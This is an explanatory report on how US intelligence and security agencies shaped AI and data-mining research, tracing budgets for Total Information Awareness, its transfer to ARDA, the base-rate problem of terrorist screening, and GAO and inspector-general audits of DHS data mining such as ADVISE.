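# How domestic surveillance and intelligence procurement have shaped AI research priorities

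## The agencies, the money and what it means to steer research

US security and intelligence agencies fund artificial intelligence (AI) research because they expect to use the results. After 11 September 2001 they funded data mining, the automated search of large databases for patterns or links that nobody specified in advance. They also funded speech recognition, machine translation, face recognition and machine learning more broadly. Later they became customers of the companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day.

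The spending is much clearer than its effect on the direction of the field. An agency steers research, as the term is used here, if its money, data, tests or purchases lead researchers or firms to take up work that they would not otherwise have taken up, or not as soon. An agency can easily pay for research without steering it, because the researchers might have done the same work anyway.

### Who pays

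DARPA, the Defense Department's agency for high-risk research, is the best-known funder. It has no laboratories. Its programme managers, who stay for a few years, pick a problem, invite proposals and choose the university and company teams that will work on it.

AI researchers had military funding, and pressure to produce militarily useful results, well before the war on terrorism began in 2001. The field's founding workshop, at Dartmouth College in 1956, ran on $7,500 from the Rockefeller Foundation, but from the 1960s through the 1990s DARPA supplied the bulk of the country's support for AI research, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999). For the first ten to fifteen years, the leading researchers felt largely free of pressure to produce immediate applications. Then the Mansfield Amendment of 1969 restricted the Defense Department to basic research of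 "direct and apparent" military use, and DARPA's managers began to press for tangible results. The Strategic Computing Program, which DARPA announced in 1983 with a plan to spend $1 billion over ten years, shifted the balance further towards applied work. Federal spending on AI research rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988, when DARPA provided $187 million of the total. The changes after 2001 that need explaining are those in the topics, the data and the customers.

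Intelligence agencies became more prominent as funders. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and secures the government's own, employs its own researchers. According to NSA's *Research Overview*, their fields include cryptologic mathematics and methods of analysing data, and the agency also works with universities and industry. In one partnership that NSA describes, students and faculty at two universities developed a machine-learning method for identifying misinformation.

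The Advanced Research and Development Activity (ARDA), housed at NSA headquarters in Fort Meade, Maryland, was modeled on DARPA but served the intelligence agencies. It paid companies and universities for work too speculative for private investors, according to a news report in SourceWatch's wiki entry *Advanced Research and Development Activity*. Its budget was secret, although some of the university research was not. Part of ARDA's portfolio came from DARPA. In 2002 and 2003 DARPA ran Total Information Awareness (TIA), which aimed to combine data mining, translation and identification tools into one counter-terrorism system. Congress withdrew the funding in late 2003 after privacy protests, and two of the most important components moved to ARDA under new names, as National Journal reported in *TIA Lives On* (2006).

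By then ARDA was about to move from NSA to the office of the Director of National Intelligence and be renamed the Disruptive Technology Office. Its successor is the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which IARPA's *History* dates to 2007. Jason Matheny, then IARPA's director, said in Route Fifty's *Machine learning* that "most of our first programs were in machine learning". In 2020 IARPA published a list of 18 AI programmes and prize challenges. One aimed to detect activities in video across several cameras, another to retrieve Swahili speech and text with little training data, and a third to estimate a person's job performance from sensor readings.

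The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which Congress created in response to the September 11 attacks, also tried to copy DARPA through its Science and Technology Directorate. Cheney and Van Atta's *The DARPA Model* lists the Homeland Security Advanced Research Projects Agency, along with IARPA, among the attempts to transplant DARPA's methods. The directorate requested $759 million for 2026, with AI as one research area among several, according to GovWin's *Department of Homeland Security FY 2026 Budget Request Highlights*. The whole department requested $118.39 billion for 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DHS Budget Request Analysis* (2026). Although the years differ, the directorate's request is plainly less than one per cent of the department's.

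### Research funding and procurement

A grant for a new method of recognising faces can affect a field differently from an order for a face recognition system. Research funding pays for knowledge, methods or prototypes, while procurement pays for a working product or service that the agency itself will use. The Pentagon lists research and development in one budget document, the Department of War's *FY 2027 President's Budget Exhibit R-1* (2026) (the Defense Department has used that name since 2025), and procurement in another, the P-1. The 2027 P-1 includes a $4.2 billion request for "Sovereign AI Infrastructure", a line that had no funding in 2025 or 2026, as Defence Blog noted in *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request*.

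In practice, the boundary between research funding and procurement is blurred. *Information Processing Techniques Office Office-Wide* (2026), a DARPA office's general call for research proposals, allows for grants, cooperative agreements, procurement contracts and "other transactions", which are flexible agreements outside the usual federal purchasing rules. A research project can therefore be classed legally as a procurement contract, and anyone who counts contracts by type will misclassify it.

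IARPA has moved closer to the intelligence agencies that buy technology. Its stated rule is that it "does not deploy technologies directly to the field" and instead hands its results to those agencies. In April 2026 it announced five AI programmes meant to build capabilities "directly applicable to mission needs" (IARPA, 2026). *IARPA Unveils Five AI-Focused Research Programs to Advance Intelligence Capabilities* (Smith, 2026) reports that IARPA offers industry prototype agreements for this work. Three months after the announcement, IARPA launched an online marketplace to connect companies with intelligence customers, according to *IARPA Launches Solutions Marketplace to Streamline Industry Engagement* (Edwards, 2026).

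Procurement steers research only if the customer's requirements, or the hope of winning the contract, lead a company to build something it otherwise would not have. A company that sells an agency the same translation service it already sells to airlines gains revenue but does not change its research programme.

### Foreign and domestic surveillance

Domestic surveillance is the collection or search of information about people inside the United States, for example by the FBI, DHS or local police. Foreign surveillance targets people abroad. American law gives people inside the country considerably more protection, but the distinction makes very little difference to how software works. A program that finds clusters in a table of telephone calls works the same way whichever country the numbers belong to, and a face matcher needs only photographs. IARPA's Babel programme, which began in 2011,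 developed speech recognition for languages such as Pashto, Tamil and Igbo because government agencies were interested in threats from particular regions. IARPA credits the programme with the development of Kaldi, an open-source speech recognition toolkit that anyone can train on English.

The institutions also overlap. ARDA drew its budget from the National Foreign Intelligence Program but worked for both the FBI and the CIA. It took over projects from TIA, an effort to mine government databases and the personal records of people in the United States. Tom Armour, who had managed one of those projects, told National Journal that ARDA pursued technology useful for analysing large amounts of phone and e-mail traffic.

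Nothing above, including the documents that National Journal obtained, establishes that NSA used TIA's tools on Americans. Robert Popp, the TIA office's former second in command, said that NSA had not used the tools for domestic eavesdropping as part of his research, but that he could not speak to what it might have done separately. The safer conclusion is that the funding agency's name is a poor guide to whether research serves foreign or domestic surveillance.

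### Five channels of influence

Agencies steer research most obviously by funding it. In 1971 DARPA committed $3 million a year for five years to computer systems that could understand continuous speech, and five major project groups began working on the problem.

Data can remain useful after its funding ends. Babel closed around the end of 2016, but government agencies still ask for its recordings, and IARPA regards the datasets and Kaldi as the programme's main legacy.

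An agency's tests influence researchers it does not fund. DARPA and the National Bureau of Standards held annual evaluations of speech recognition systems, and AT&T and Cambridge University took part alongside DARPA's contractors. The evaluations used the common task method, in which participants compete regularly on a shared dataset and are scored by a fixed metric. The National Research Council found that all the participants rapidly adopted whichever techniques did best, and added that the practice may have narrowed the range of approaches.

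Companies have a reason to design for one customer when that customer buys from them or might do so. The $4.2 billion request for military AI infrastructure gives suppliers such a reason.

People carry priorities from one institution to another. Matheny went from IARPA to the White House, where he advised on technology and national security, and then became head of the RAND Corporation, a research institute. In October 2026, Jay Clayton took on the White House's AI portfolio while serving as Director of National Intelligence, according to DiMolfetta's *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (2026). The Office of the Director of National Intelligence also gives universities grants to prepare future intelligence staff, according to its *Press Releases*.

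### What would prove steering

DARPA is open about wanting to steer AI research. Its AI Forge programme, run with the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office, will pay university teams to study how AI systems reach their outputs, how to keep them under control and how to make them withstand attack. According to NSF, frontier AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies met to agree on the problems, and the resulting report contains 15 research challenges. DARPA argues in *AI Forge* (2026) that a focus on security and reliability "helps steer the broader AI community" towards capabilities that national security requires, and that private industry underfunds these problems because they lack an immediate commercial payoff.

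The case for steering depends on that last argument, which is a claim about what would happen without the programme. If it is right, AI Forge will produce work that would otherwise not exist. If companies and universities would have studied the same problems anyway, DARPA will have paid for the work without redirecting much of it. DARPA's *AI Forge*, the programme's web page, presents the nearly 130 responses to its request for information as proof of nationwide demand. But they are not evidence for either possibility, because a laboratory that had already worked on interpretability for years would also have had good reason to reply.

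Proof of steering therefore takes a comparison between what researchers did and what they would have done without the agency. Nobody can observe the second, so a stand-in has to do: a similar topic that got no money, say, or the same topic after the money stopped. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agency begins to fund a topic and the papers on it go from 100 to 180 a year, while papers on a similar topic without agency money go from 100 to 150. The estimated effect is

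(180 − 100) − (150 − 100) = 30

papers a year, and not 80. Even the 30 rests on two assumptions: that both topics would have grown equally without the agency, and that its money did not affect the second one.

If research grows after a budget rises, that doesn't show how much of the growth the budget caused. Cheaper computers and more plentiful data help researchers with and without grants. Funders like topics that already look promising, so growth in research can lead to a bigger budget. Public money can also replace private money that a firm would have spent anyway.

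Labels are also unreliable, because researchers can redescribe existing work to suit a new funding call and agencies rename projects for their own reasons. TIA's prototype system became "Basketball" at ARDA, and although its description used exactly the same language as before, someone reading the budget lines would see one project end and another begin.

Speech recognition allows a rough comparison between DARPA's contractors and a group outside its programme, at IBM. DARPA ended its first speech programme after five years, amid a dispute over how to test the results, and did not fund the planned sequel. IBM continued its work and made important contributions, so the field did not depend on DARPA alone. But IBM also benefited from DARPA's programme. James and Janet Baker, who joined IBM in 1975, had developed a statistical approach to speech at Carnegie Mellon, one of the programme's main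 contractors. Because of this spillover, a benefit to research other than the work the agency paid for, a simple contrast between DARPA's contractors and IBM would understate what DARPA did. However, some scholars trace Carnegie Mellon's use of the key statistical technique largely to engineers and statisticians outside AI.

The origin of TIA is just as mixed. In a 2007 interview that appears in DARPA's *Dr. Tony Tether*, Tether, who directed the agency from 2001 to 2009, called TIA a programme that "we really wouldn't have started, except for 9-11". But he also recalled that DARPA had been developing technology against stateless threats since the mid-1990s, and that the former colleague who brought him the idea had tried to start such a programme a couple of years earlier. By his account, the attacks determined when DARPA brought this work together. His recollections do not establish whether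 they also changed which techniques researchers worked on.

The available evidence is of several kinds, and they bear on different parts of the problem:

- Budgets: what an agency planned to pay for, how much and when. Classified programmes leave gaps.
- Audits: which systems agencies actually built or ran, as opposed to what they announced.
- Evaluation records: the tasks an agency set, who entered and how quickly the scores improved. Leaked documents can add whether the agency then put the technology to use.
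- Papers, patents and funding calls: whether topics shifted, and whether they shifted towards what the funder had asked for. Interviews can supply the researchers' reasons, with the usual allowance for memory and self-interest.
- Statistical studies of contracts: an estimate of the missing comparison, provided that the firms with contracts resemble those without. The strongest of these studies concern China.
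- Contracts and court records: what an agency demanded of a company, and what the company accepted or refused.

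## Budget records: data mining research under Total Information Awareness and after

The budget of Total Information Awareness (TIA) is unusually well documented because members of Congress spent much of 2003 trying to find out what the project cost. In November 2002 Edward Aldridge, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, said that it had $10 million for fiscal year 2003, but the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, counted $112 million for the same year. A March 2003 Congressional Research Service briefing for legislators, *Total Information Awareness Programs*, put the cost at $137.5 million for that year and $317 million for the three years from 2001.

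### One programme, several prices

These figures all come from the same DARPA budget but differ because people meant different things by TIA. Aldridge meant only the work of joining DARPA's tools into a prototype, which began in fiscal year 2003. DARPA's budget documents linked seven other research efforts to that prototype, and including them brings the 2003 cost to $110.6 million. EPIC's *Total Information Awareness Related Programs Budget* lists the same eight items, each rounded to the nearest million, so its total is slightly higher.

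The $137.5 million was the budget request for the whole Information Awareness Office, which DARPA set up in January 2002 under John Poindexter, a retired admiral. The office managed 16 research efforts, and DARPA's director, Tony Tether, told congressional staff that all of them counted as TIA. By that definition, the three-year cost is $317 million, but $80 million of it was for fiscal year 2001, which ended 19 days after the September 11 attacks and before the office existed. News reports from July 2003, such as KDnuggets' *Senate cuts off TIA funding* (2003), referred to a "$54 million program", which matches what DARPA planned to spend on the prototype alone from 2003 to 2005.

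The $10 million figure is far too low as a measure of the research, since it leaves out the component programmes, where universities and companies were developing the methods. The $317 million figure is too high because it includes other work, such as a "smart phone" for getting logistical support to troops in the field.

### What grew after September 2001

The Congressional Research Service sorted the office's programmes by purpose. The amounts are in millions of dollars.

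| Purpose | 2001 | 2002 | 2003 (request) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data mining and analysis | 29.2 | 38.2 | 53.0 |
| – Human ID at a Distance | 11.8 | 15.9 | 14.5 |
| – Evidence Extraction and Link Discovery | 17.3 | 14.4 | 14.0 |
| – Genisys | 0.0 | 0.0 | 11.0 |
| – Bio-surveillance | 0.0 | 8.0 | 13.5 |
| Machine translation | 36.5 | 35.8 | 35.5 |
| Protection of information infrastructure | 0.0 | 2.0 | 9.5 |
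| Tools for high-level decision-makers | 14.4 | 23.5 | 39.5 |
| Whole office | 80.0 | 99.5 | 137.5 |

The budget for data mining rose by $23.8 million, or 82 per cent, while that for translation fell by $1 million. This contrast suggests that the attacks changed DARPA's priorities among topics, as well as the total it wanted to spend. The main translation programmes also served intelligence analysts, so their budget should have grown too if DARPA had put more money into everything useful against terrorism.

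It is harder to say how much they changed. The whole increase in data-mining funding comes from two new programmes, Genisys and Bio-surveillance. Combined funding for the two older programmes fell from $29.1 million to $28.5 million. Bio-surveillance was first funded in fiscal year 2002, which began less than three weeks after the attacks, so DARPA may well have planned it before them. Genisys is the only data-mining programme that clearly came afterwards.

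The data mining category is also loosely defined. It includes research on recognising people from sensor data (Human ID at a Distance) and on detecting disease outbreaks (Bio-surveillance). Without these two projects, the data mining total rises only from $17.3 million to $25.0 million, and it falls between 2001 and 2002. Tools for decision-makers, such as war games and software for group reasoning, gained $25.1 million, slightly more than data mining did even with the two projects included.

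The 2003 column also contains requests, and some of the amounts later changed. DARPA's *Report to Congress regarding the Terrorism Information Awareness Program* (2003) lists $12.3 million for Evidence Extraction and Link Discovery in 2002 and $16.6 million in 2003, an increase, whereas the earlier figures show a slight decrease.

The budgets fit Tether's account that the attacks determined when DARPA brought existing work together. The agency moved the older programmes into one office, started a few new ones and paid for a prototype to connect them. It planned to keep expanding the work and requested $169.2 million for 2004.

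### What DARPA asked researchers to do

Evidence Extraction and Link Discovery (EELD) was meant to find connections among people, organisations, places and events. DARPA denied that this was data mining in the commercial sense. A retailer looks for patterns that many customers share, whereas an intelligence analyst usually starts from one suspicious report and follows it to a few people. The pattern that matters to the analyst may be extremely rare.

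The work had three parts. Evidence extraction meant using software to find relationships in written reports and record them. Existing programs could pick out names and attributes with 90 to 95 per cent accuracy, and DARPA hoped for the same accuracy on statements about who had dealt with whom. Link discovery meant storing those relationships as a graph, with people, places and organisations as points joined by lines, and searching outwards for further connections. Pattern learning meant using software to work out from examples which combinations of links distinguish a plot from ordinary business.

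This technical problem also arose outside intelligence work. In a 2002 talk, *Evidence Extraction and Link Discovery Program*, the programme's manager, Ted Senator, contrasted it with fraud detection, which looks for outliers. A careful terrorist tries to make each transaction look normal. Getting a pilot's licence or paying cash for a last-minute air ticket is not suspicious in itself, but the combination may be. Standard learning methods treated every record as a separate case, so EELD's researchers needed methods that learn from the connections between records.

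Genisys was meant to make it easier to search several agencies' databases at once. Analysts had to know that each database existed, have permission to use it, and understand how it was organized and what its terms meant. The main contractor, AlphaTech, and its subcontractor, Oracle, were to write software that handled those details, so that analysts could query many databases as if they were one. Researchers also had to attach probabilities to facts that might be wrong or that contradicted one another. A related project built an artificial population of ordinary people, harmless eccentrics and terrorists, so that researchers could search invented purchases and journeys instead of real people's records.

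The goal of Human ID at a Distance was to recognise people from far off, by day or night and in any weather, when they were not cooperating and might be in disguise. Researchers were to combine face recognition with other cues, such as the way a person walks. Bio-surveillance researchers looked for early signs of a covert biological attack in unconventional data on the health of people, farm animals and crops. A prototype was planned for an area the size of Norfolk, Virginia.

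### Three million false alarms

Computer scientists objected to data mining for terrorists because when almost nobody in a population is a terrorist, even a very accurate test will mostly flag innocent people. As a hypothetical example, suppose 3,000 people in a country of 300 million are plotting an attack, and a system detects 99 per cent of them but wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. It would flag 2,970 plotters and about 3 million innocent people.

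Plotters flagged: 0.99 × 3,000 = 2,970

Innocent people flagged: 0.01 × (300,000,000 − 3,000) = 2,999,970

Investigators would have to check about 1,010 innocent people for every plotter. In January 2003, Barbara Simons and Eugene Spafford of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, wrote to the Senate Armed Services Committee about TIA. The Congressional Research Service cites their letter for an estimate that a highly accurate system would produce 3 million false alarms a year.

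The Research Service also worked through its own example, which it called optimistic. In it, investigators have narrowed the search to a million records, 5,000 of them belonging to terrorists. The system flags 30 per cent of the terrorists and 30 per cent of everyone else, so 1,500 of the 300,000 flagged records, or one in 200, belong to terrorists. Because the system flags both groups at the same rate, investigators would do as well by drawing names at random. With the rates that researchers had achieved on credit card fraud, 50 per cent detection and 20 per cent false alarms, about one in 80 flagged records would belong to a terrorist.

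In November 2003 the Army's chief scientist, Thomas Killion, said that a project using airline-passenger data had identified terrorists with 83 per cent accuracy, according to *Defense officials lament lost data-mining opportunities* (Clark, 2003). Nobody can tell whether that was a success without knowing how many innocent passengers the project flagged.

DARPA replied that a suspect would have to fail several checks, which would help a great deal if the checks were independent. In the invented example, a second check as accurate as the first would leave 2,940 plotters and about 30,000 innocent people under suspicion, roughly ten for each plotter. But two checks that rely on the same wrong address will produce the same error, and the Research Service warned that linking large databases could compound their errors.

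EELD's defenders had a better answer, that the programme did not propose to screen the population at all. Ted Senator described three places to start a search: unusual coincidences in large transaction databases, known warning signs in streams of data, or people already named in police and intelligence reports. EELD started with the people already named, partly because law and policy restricted the use of transaction databases. If 3,000 people have a recorded connection to a known suspect, and 300 of them are plotters, the same 99-per-cent system would correctly flag 297 plotters and wrongly flag only 27 other people.

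Link analysis that starts from known suspects misses the other 2,700 plotters, who have no recorded connection to anybody under suspicion. DARPA wanted to find such people too, and hoped that EELD would give warning of attacks by "known or, more important, unknown individuals or groups". Under its plan for TIA, experts would imagine an attack and list the purchases and journeys needed to carry it out, and analysts would then search databases for that pattern. The base-rate objection applies in full to such a search, unless something else has already narrowed the list. The reply to that objection is therefore a good defence of link analysis from known suspects, but not of everything DARPA proposed.

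In *Information Awareness*, Jensen, Rattigan and Blau (2003) argued that most of the technical criticism relied on simplistic assumptions about the data and design of such systems. They simulated a more realistic system, and Jensen reported that its accuracy and effect on privacy could be substantially improved. The system was hypothetical, and Jensen was one of EELD's own researchers.

DARPA held that if its methods could not find terrorists even in simulated data, there was no reason to continue. In May 2003 it was only beginning to test for false alarms and had no results. Five years later, the National Academies' *The Total/Terrorist Information Awareness Program*, an appendix to a National Research Council report on privacy and counter-terrorism, noted that no results of TIA's evaluations had become public. The report's committee concluded that identifying terrorists automatically was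 "neither feasible as an objective nor desirable as a goal" of technology development, as quoted in The Noisy Channel's *NRC Report* (2008).

### The data miners defend their field

Data mining researchers worried more about their reputation than about false alarms. In February 2003 Gregory Piatetsky-Shapiro, who ran the field's newsletter, KDnuggets, announced a readers' poll and wrote that he feared criticism of TIA would cause a backlash against data mining in general (Piatetsky-Shapiro (2003), in *Is data mining being perceived as a threat to civil liberties?*). Of the 124 voters, 38 per cent thought that many people now saw data mining as a threat because of TIA, and another 36 per cent thought that a few privacy advocates did (KDnuggets (2003), *Is Data Mining a Threat to Civil Liberties*).

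That summer the executive committee of SIGKDD, the ACM's special interest group on data mining, published an open letter titled *"Data Mining" Is NOT Against Civil Liberties*. Piatetsky-Shapiro (2003), announcing it in July, explained that it was a response to press coverage of TIA, much of which had put data mining in a bad light. In August the newsletter reported that data miners in another of its polls opposed cutting off all of TIA's funding (KDnuggets (2003)). The letter and the polls show that people in the field thought they had something to lose, but not that TIA had changed anyone's research.

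### Congress closes TIA and leaves a door open

In January 2003 Senator Russ Feingold introduced a bill to suspend TIA's data mining (Feingold (2003), in *Statements on Introduced Bills and Joint Resolutions*). In February Congress adopted Senator Ron Wyden's amendment, which would cut off funding unless the administration explained the programme within 90 days. DARPA delivered its report on 20 May and renamed the programme Terrorism Information Awareness, because the old name had made some people think of dossiers on American citizens.

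On 17 July the Senate unanimously passed a defence bill with no money for TIA, although the House had voted only to restrict the programme's use on US citizens. Later that month the press discovered that Poindexter's office was also studying a futures market in which analysts would bet on terrorist attacks. Poindexter, already notorious for his part in the Iran-Contra scandal of the 1980s, had to resign in August.

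The final law, Section 8131 of the defence appropriations act for 2004, banned spending on TIA, its components and "any successor program". The same paragraph exempted "processing, analysis, and collaboration tools for counterterrorism foreign intelligence" described in a classified annex and paid for from the foreign intelligence budget. Agencies could deploy those tools only for military operations abroad, or for foreign intelligence work that was wholly overseas or wholly directed at non-US citizens.

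The annex's existence was public from the start, but its contents were not. According to a Technology Review article quoted in *NSA Warrantless Wiretapping and Total Information Awareness* (Schneier, 2006), sources who had seen the annex later said it preserved funding for components that moved to other agencies, including two that moved to ARDA.

Shane Harris, who revealed the move to ARDA in National Journal, had e-mails from Hicks & Associates, the consulting firm with a $19 million contract for the TIA prototype. In them, an executive at the firm told subcontractors that "a new sponsor has come forward" and that they would now call the work Basketball. Genoa II, a project to help teams of analysts and policy-makers anticipate attacks, became Topsail. SAIC, the firm's parent company, won a $3.7 million contract under that name in October 2005, but by early 2006 the Air Force laboratory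 that managed Topsail's contracts was cancelling it for lack of funds.

The text of Section 8131 allowed the transfer, but Wyden, who had helped lead the campaign against TIA, apparently did not know where the projects had gone. At a Senate hearing in February 2006, he asked whether they were continuing elsewhere. The Director of National Intelligence and the head of the FBI said they did not know. Michael Hayden, who had directed NSA until the previous year, offered to answer in closed session, according to the transcript in Democracy Now!'s *Total Information Awareness Lives On Inside the National Security Agency*.

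The survival of Basketball and Topsail doesn't establish that ARDA also took over EELD or Genisys, because the Research Service had classed both the prototype and Genoa II as tools for decision-makers. There is better evidence that ARDA paid for data mining of its own. Harris reported in Government Executive's *Two controversial counter-terror programs share parallels* that in September 2002, a year before TIA closed, ARDA awarded $64 million in contracts for a programme called Novel Intelligence from Massive Data. Former officials described it as a spin-off from the work of Poindexter's team, and at least six contractors worked on both.

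That is a large sum compared with the $53 million that DARPA requested for data mining in 2003, although the contracts may have run for several years. It also weakens any conclusion drawn from DARPA's budget alone, because ARDA's budget was secret and the comparison between data mining and translation covers only the spending that Congress's researchers could see.

Contracts are also poor evidence that an agency used the tools. ARDA kept TIA's test network running under a new name, and NSA had at least 15 connection points on it by December 2004. But one former official told Harris that when NSA's researchers tried TIA's experimental tools on their own data, the tools crashed under the load.

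The closure seems to have discouraged some research outside ARDA. According to Clark, defence officials told an advisory committee in November 2003 that it had hampered other data-mining work, including a halted project to identify suicide bombers overseas. These officials wanted the restrictions loosened, so they had a stake in saying this. But Killion also said in an interview that the Army was not pursuing further uses of the passenger-data work, partly because of privacy concerns.

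### The privacy research

One part of TIA, its privacy research, found no new sponsor, as far as is publicly known. DARPA had hired the Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), formerly part of Xerox, to work out how analysts could search personal data without learning more than they were entitled to. DARPA budgeted $3.9 million for this work in 2003 and planned to spend $5.9 million in 2005.

PARC proposed a "privacy appliance", a device between the analyst and a database, controlled by an oversight authority. It would remove identities from the records before the analyst saw them, and reveal a name only if the evidence justified it and someone with authority agreed. It would also keep a log that nobody could alter, so that misuse left a trace. The hardest part was preventing analysts from inferring identities, since several harmless answers can together identify a person. The device therefore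 had to track what each analyst had already learned and refuse further answers beyond a set threshold.

In his first article, Harris wrote only that the privacy technologies in the prototype "may have been discontinued or scaled back" after the move to ARDA. Four months later, he reported in Government Executive that ARDA had dropped both the multimillion-dollar privacy programme and the work on audit trails. The National Academies also reported that PARC's work on the appliance ended with TIA's funding. Their appendix called the outcome ironic because Congress had acted to protect privacy, but research on managing the privacy risks of data mining stopped while various agencies continued to mine data.

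PARC developed the appliance while DARPA funded it and stopped when the funding ended, so it probably would not have done this work, or not then, without the agency. This before-and-after comparison is the clearest sign of steering in TIA's budget history. The effect on the wider field was smaller. The appendix cites papers from 2005 on privacy in databases, by researchers who evidently had other support.

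### New research or new labels

For the rest of TIA, the budget can't settle whether researchers changed direction or relabelled existing work.

Ted Senator's talk is more informative than the budget because he named the teams and described each one's work, repeatedly using the word "extending". Daphne Koller of Stanford had extended her earlier work on probabilistic relational models, which are statistical models of records that refer to one another. Jude Shavlik and collaborators at Wisconsin and Texas were extending inductive logic programming, a way of learning logical rules from examples. SRA International already sold NetOwl and was adding the kinds of links that interested intelligence agencies. Metron was adapting mathematical tracking methods to recognise terrorist plans as they unfolded.

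These teams already had their methods, and DARPA gave them a new problem, which could still have steered their research. SRA had little obvious reason to add those particular links except to serve intelligence customers, and Metron's application came directly from the programme's purpose. Koller's case is much less clear, since a theorist might well have generalised her own models for other reasons. The speaker was also a programme manager addressing contractors, so he had good reason to present the projects as parts of one plan.

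DARPA began preliminary work on EELD in 1999 and the full programme in fiscal year 2001, so the attacks of September 2001 could not have started this line of work.

After the summer of 2003, contractors and researchers also had a reason to avoid labels associated with TIA. Hicks & Associates reminded its staff to refer to TIA as terminated, while the prototype continued under another name. Academics already had a second name for data mining. Piatetsky-Shapiro joked to a reporter, "But even if the Senate bans data mining ..." (KDnuggets (2003)).

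## Audits: data mining in homeland security

In May 2003, while senators were still arguing over TIA, Congress's auditors began to survey data mining in the rest of the government. The General Accounting Office (renamed the Government Accountability Office, or GAO, in 2004) defined data mining broadly, as any use of databases, statistics and modelling to find hidden patterns and infer rules that predict future results. That definition covers searches for terrorists as well as a Navy system that calculates how often ship parts fail.

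### The 2004 survey

GAO's *Data Mining* (2004) surveyed the chief information officers of 128 departments and agencies about whether they ran or planned data mining. Auditors then interviewed the manager of each system by telephone, using a fixed set of questions, and sent the answers back to the agencies to check. They also searched technical publications for efforts that agencies had not mentioned, and added them if the agency agreed. Of the 121 agencies that replied, 52 reported 199 efforts, of which 131 were in operation and 68 were planned.

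Very few of the data mining efforts concerned terrorism. Agencies listed improving service or performance as the purpose of 65 efforts, detecting crime as the purpose of 15, and analyzing intelligence or detecting terrorists as the purpose of only 14. Personal information was used in 122 efforts, including 36 that also drew on data from private companies, such as credit reports and card transactions.

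Some of the entries were commercial products, such as Business Objects, an off-the-shelf package the Air Force used for personnel records. An agency that buys such a product gets data mining without paying for new research.

Seven agencies, including the CIA, NSA and the Army, did not reply. DHS was the only one of the 52 that never checked its entries. The survey's most serious gap as evidence about research is the omission of work at DARPA and the DHS Science and Technology Directorate. Both answered that they had no data mining, operational or planned, but DARPA had been funding Evidence Extraction and Link Discovery (EELD) for years, and the directorate had started work on a large data mining system in early 2003.

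Both may have answered in good faith. DARPA had always denied that EELD was data mining in the commercial sense, and an agency that pays others to do research may not think it has a system. However, NASA listed a basic research programme among its efforts, so the survey did not exclude research. The survey is a good guide to the systems that civilian agencies were running in 2004, but it does not reliably show what research security agencies were funding.

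### How ADVISE worked and who built it

The directorate's unreported system was ADVISE, short for Analysis, Dissemination, Visualization, Insight, and Semantic Enhancement. According to the DHS Office of Inspector General's *ADVISE Could Support Intelligence Analysis More Effectively* (2007), it began with talks between the directorate and the Energy Department's national laboratories, including Lawrence Livermore and Pacific Northwest, which had experience building such technology for another intelligence agency. Los Alamos and Oak Ridge also worked on it and appear in slides from about 2005 that the DHS Privacy Office (2007) released to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group.

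ADVISE was a kit for building link-analysis systems, and resembled EELD in treating people, organisations and events as points on a graph. GAO's *Data Mining* (2007) describes three layers:

- Software in the first layer converted incoming records to a common format, which defined the kinds of entity the system could hold, their attributes and the possible relationships between them.
- The second layer joined all these facts into one large "semantic graph". If two records mentioned exactly the same item, they met at a single point.
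- In the third layer, analysts searched the graph. They could start from a name and follow its links, or describe a pattern and receive an alert whenever new data matched it.

GAO's example of a pattern to search for is everyone travelling from the United States to the Middle East in the next six months. Nearly all of those travellers would be innocent, so such a search has the same base-rate problem as TIA. GAO also warned that ADVISE might confuse people with similar names, or link someone to terrorism based on data that another agency had collected for a different purpose.

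The inspector general's audit breaks down the programme's budget by year, here in millions of dollars.

| | 2003 | 2004 | 2005 | 2006 | 2007 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.26 |
| Development | 3.10 | 8.30 | 7.00 | 4.19 | 1.00 | 23.59 |
| Pilot deployments | 1.90 | 3.20 | 7.30 | 4.25 | 0 | 16.65 |
| Operational prototype | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
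| Total | 5.00 | 11.50 | 14.50 | 8.50 | 2.50 | 42.00 |

Research accounts for $260,000 of ADVISE's $42 million, or 0.6 per cent. The DHS Office of Inspector General explained that the programme relied on research the laboratories had already done. On these figures, ADVISE can hardly have steered any research.

But the figures leave out related work funded from other budgets, which an auditor who looked only at ADVISE's accounts would miss. The DHS Privacy Office slides credit an Energy Department computing programme with new algorithms for dividing a semantic graph among many processors. When a search passes from one processor's part of the graph to another's, the processors have to exchange messages, and the algorithms reportedly cut this traffic by a factor of 10 to 100. The slides present the algorithms as a contribution to DHS's own threat analysis.

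### A system with one or two users

The main pilot, the Threat-Vulnerability Integration System, went to the department's intelligence office in January 2005. The directorate planned to put it on more than 100 analysts' desktops by the summer of 2007, but only one or two analysts had access at any one time, according to the DHS Office of Inspector General.

The pilot had too little data to be useful. The laboratories had identified about 50 sources inside the department and 100 outside it, but after two years the system held seven small datasets. The directorate had assumed that the analysts could supply the rest, but the analysts had no direct access to the source databases and no authority to negotiate for it. Much of the data they did have was text, such as reports and e-mails, and someone had to mark the relevant passages by hand before the system could use them. Most analysts kept using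 Analyst's Notebook, a commercial program that also draws links between people and events.

The intended customers had little influence on the design. The intelligence office was new and its staff kept changing, so the directorate took many of its requirements from analysts at the laboratories, who worked on long-term problems and had time to prepare data. The directorate measured performance by criteria such as how many facts the system could process at once, not ease of use. The inspector general's account suggests that the laboratories mostly extended their earlier work.

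Analysts at the laboratories were much happier with ADVISE. Those studying weapons of mass destruction used their pilot to find previously unknown connections between organised crime and terrorism. Federal and state analysts also generally rated the system well in a test with simulated data in early 2007. However, the data for that test was already loaded, and loading data was the main difficulty in the intelligence office.

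### Live data about real people

The E-Government Act of 2002 requires agencies to assess privacy effects before developing or buying technology that handles personal information. The department's Privacy Office told the directorate that ADVISE needed no assessment because the tool itself contained no data. In July 2006 the office told Congress that the tool alone did not perform data mining. It did not know that the pilots had by then been running on real data for at least 18 months.

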